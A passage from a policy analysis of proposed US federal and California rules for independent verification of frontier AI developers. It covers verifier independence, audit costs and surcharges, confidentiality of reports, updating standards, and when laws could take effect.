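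California's suggestion that the state assign verifiers deals with the conflict of interest more directly. If developers couldn't choose their verifier, a verifier wouldn't gain business from a reputation for leniency. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to be able to revoke the licences of verifiers that lose their independence or expertise.

### Incumbents, secrets and outdated standards

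Regulation often favours large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it doesn't touch most small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said it covers "only the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. An audit that cost $10 million a year would take about 3% of AI spending at a company that had just reached the large tier. A verifier at the same price would take about 0.3% at a company that had just become very large. The costs would fall mainly on the incumbents. A fast-growing challenger would still face a jump in costs when it crossed a threshold, and incumbents' lawyers would know the rules much better.

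California's panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. The purpose may be good, but the state would be taxing work it wants developers to pay for. If developers can negotiate the fee, the surcharge gives them a small extra reason to choose a cheaper and less thorough audit.

If officials receive unredacted findings, more people could leak them. The federal bill exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act and lets developers impose only narrow security rules on verifiers. The verifier must disclose any rule that materially limited its work. This is a better balance than in Illinois, where a developer could restrict note-taking without a similar test of whether the restriction was needed.

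Reports would be less well protected in the hands of state attorneys general. The bill doesn't make clear whether those who opt in would get full or redacted reports, and the federal exemption wouldn't cover copies in a state's files. Dozens of offices might hold descriptions of how to defeat a frontier model's safeguards. Officials in most states probably need only the redacted version, with a way to request more when they investigate a particular company.

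Singer and colleagues warn that rules written now may also go out of date quickly. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill doesn't write any single testing method into law. Verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year.

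Fathom's argument works best if someone other than the developer chooses among the competitors, which the bill doesn't require. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish minimum standards based on California's legal requirements, and separate advanced standards based on emerging best practice. This offered another way to keep standards current, because officials could have tried out new tests in the advanced standards before making them compulsory.

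### When new rules could start

Congress is unlikely to act soon. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since 23 July, when the House sent the bill to two committees. Wiblin reported in December that an override of state AI laws was "basically off the table" for the rest of the session. The bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

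California could move faster. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. Wiblin noticed that Becerra's response to the report didn't mention the cap on AI systems doing AI research.

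Developers may challenge a new law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that compulsory disclosures violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown denies them due process. Some may decide not to sue. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation.

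By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks that would be too late, because he believes full recursive self-improvement might begin as early as the summer of 2027. Legislators could make a law effective as soon as the governor signs it, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the bill's supporters might have to weaken it to get enough votes. If Becerra called a special session, a simple majority would be enough, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.
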